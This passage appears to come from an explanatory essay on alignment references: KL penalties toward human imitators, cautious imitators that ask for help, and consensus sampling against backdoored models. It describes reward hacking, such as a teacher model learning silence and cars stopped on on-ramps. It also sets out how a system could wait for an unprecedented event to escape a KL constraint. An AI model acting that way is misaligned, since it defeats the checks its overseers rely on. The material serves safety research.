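To pass at the second level, predictions must be calibrated in every group that the tests can pick out. This is the same kind of calibration as in the COMPAS dispute, and it still conflicts with equal error rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that reasonably small programs can always pass the first two levels. At the top two, under plausible assumptions, some predictors have to be far more complex than the tests they face. They conclude that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the program, since faults can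 go undetected when auditors see only past predictions.

Later work extends the method. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for outcomes that aren't just yes or no. *Supersimulators* (2025) proves that, in a related setting, a simulator can pass tests much more complex than itself.

Using nature as the reference tests whether a program's predictions are accurate, not whether the outcomes it predicts are good. A program that correctly predicts whom a prejudiced manager will hire passes the test. But new outcomes keep occurring, so there is always something to check the predictions against. When the reference is a trusted person, there is no record of what that person would do in a situation that has never come up.

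### Close to the imitation, far from the human

Developers therefore train a model to imitate people, and use the imitation as the reference. They then train the system for reward, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, the average over what the system does of the logarithm of a probability ratio:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) · log₂[π(a)/β(a)],

where π is the system and β the imitation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote that all the leading language models of the time were trained this way. (The first author is Michael Cohen, not the Aloni Cohen who studied copyright.)

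Their objection is that a system can stay close to an imitation of a person while being far from the person. Suppose an administrator never deletes the security logs. After about a thousand examples, a cautious imitator might still give deletion a probability of one in 1,000, because it can't rule it out. A system that always deletes the logs is then only about 10 bits away from the imitator, but infinitely far from the administrator.

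More data doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that weighs every computable theory of how the human behaves, giving more weight to theories with shorter programs. For any such theory, there is another in which the human behaves the same way until some event that has never happened, such as the first email of 2030, and then starts maximising the system's reward. The data so far can't distinguish the two theories. If the second theory's program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first theory's weight.

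The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to the human becoming a ruthless maximiser. A system can wait for an unprecedented event, diverge from the imitator by about Δ bits once, and maximise its reward from then on. The simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex as the imitator gets more data, but its complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

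The researchers also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it whenever a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The base model, Mixtral, was the reference policy and also wrote the student's lines. The total KL budget for a conversation was either 10 or 20 nats. Even 10 nats would allow the trained teacher to always do something that Mixtral would do in only 1 of 22,000 conversations.

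The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns, and silence was a simple pattern that used little more to continue. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's conversations better 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger. The experiment shows that a system can stay close to an imitation of people while acting in a way that hardly any of those people would. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, and a silent teacher isn't catastrophic.

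KL divergence is also an average, so a penalty on it can allow changes in probability that a quantilizer's cap would forbid. Raising an action's probability from one in a trillion to 1% adds only about a third of a bit to the divergence, while a 0.1-quantilizer could raise it only to one in 100 billion. If the reward overrates that action by enough, the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty yet be no more useful than the base model. The reward models they measured didn't seem to have such errors, though they warn that future ones might.

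Another approach penalizes the system for straying from the situations the reference policy reaches. In a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a system earned a high score by making cars stop indefinitely on a motorway's on-ramps, where human drivers hardly ever stop. The paper proves a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when the system avoids such unfamiliar situations. But there may be no right setting for the penalty. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether any setting would rank a truly good policy above both a safe, mediocre policy and a cheating one. In one of its four small test worlds, no setting did so in any of the runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a poor reference also limits how good the system can become.

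### An imitator that asks

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already described a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible theories of the human, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and uses the probability left over to ask for help:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
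| Archive the logs | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Leave them alone | 10% | 29.9% | 19% | 10% |
| Delete them | 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the human | | | | 20% |

If one of the theories is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. Any limit on a policy's distance from the imitator then also holds for its distance from the human, and actions the human would never take keep a probability of zero. The imitator queries the human less often as it learns.

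Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic system. Several separately trained models could stand in for the theories, but the 2024 paper expresses reluctance to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because all of the models might miss the right theory. It also acknowledges that staying close to human behaviour may prevent a superhuman system from performing at its best.

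### What would alignment's ideal world be?

To allow for systems that do better than people, researchers need a better reference than a person at work. Christiano has suggested idealised human deliberation, roughly what people would decide if they had far more time and help to think. Nobody could hold such a deliberation. The cryptographers' trusted party doesn't exist either, but cryptographers know exactly what it would announce. Nobody can work out what the deliberation would conclude, and the conclusion might depend on who took part and what they read first, so researchers can't yet test or prove that a system is close to it.

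The clean room suggests a more modest ideal world, which is the same system without some particular influence. For example, a developer that distrusts one supplier of training data could train a second model without that data and require that the original model not be much more likely than the second to produce any harmful output. The developer can build this reference model, but the comparison only limits the harm the supplier can add, so both models may still be bad.

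Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to certify any particular model. They assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output y from it, and accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

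If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it gives no answer. The chance of returning y in each round is the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the safe models. The risk of a harmful output over R rounds is therefore at most R times the safe models' average risk. If two of three models are safe and each causes harm once in a million answers, then ten rounds give a risk of at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

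The algorithm also needs the safe models to agree often enough for it to produce an answer. If they overlap by 20%, it fails to answer up to 35% of the time after ten rounds, and for long texts the overlap may be close to zero. As with near access-freeness, the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Someone still has to justify the assumption that s of the models are safe. This assumption is more plausible when the risk is a backdoor, which an attacker would have to plant in several models, than when it is a weakness that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts already defeat the safeguards of many models.

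In differential privacy, nobody has to certify the reference database, because Alice only needs to know that her record isn't in it, whether or not she trusts the rest of the data. With a quantilizer, someone has to check how often the trusted policy causes serious harm. To be 95% confident that it does so less than once in a million decisions, they would have to observe about three million decisions with no serious harm. Those decisions would also have to resemble the ones the system will face, which nobody can ensure for situations that have never occurred.
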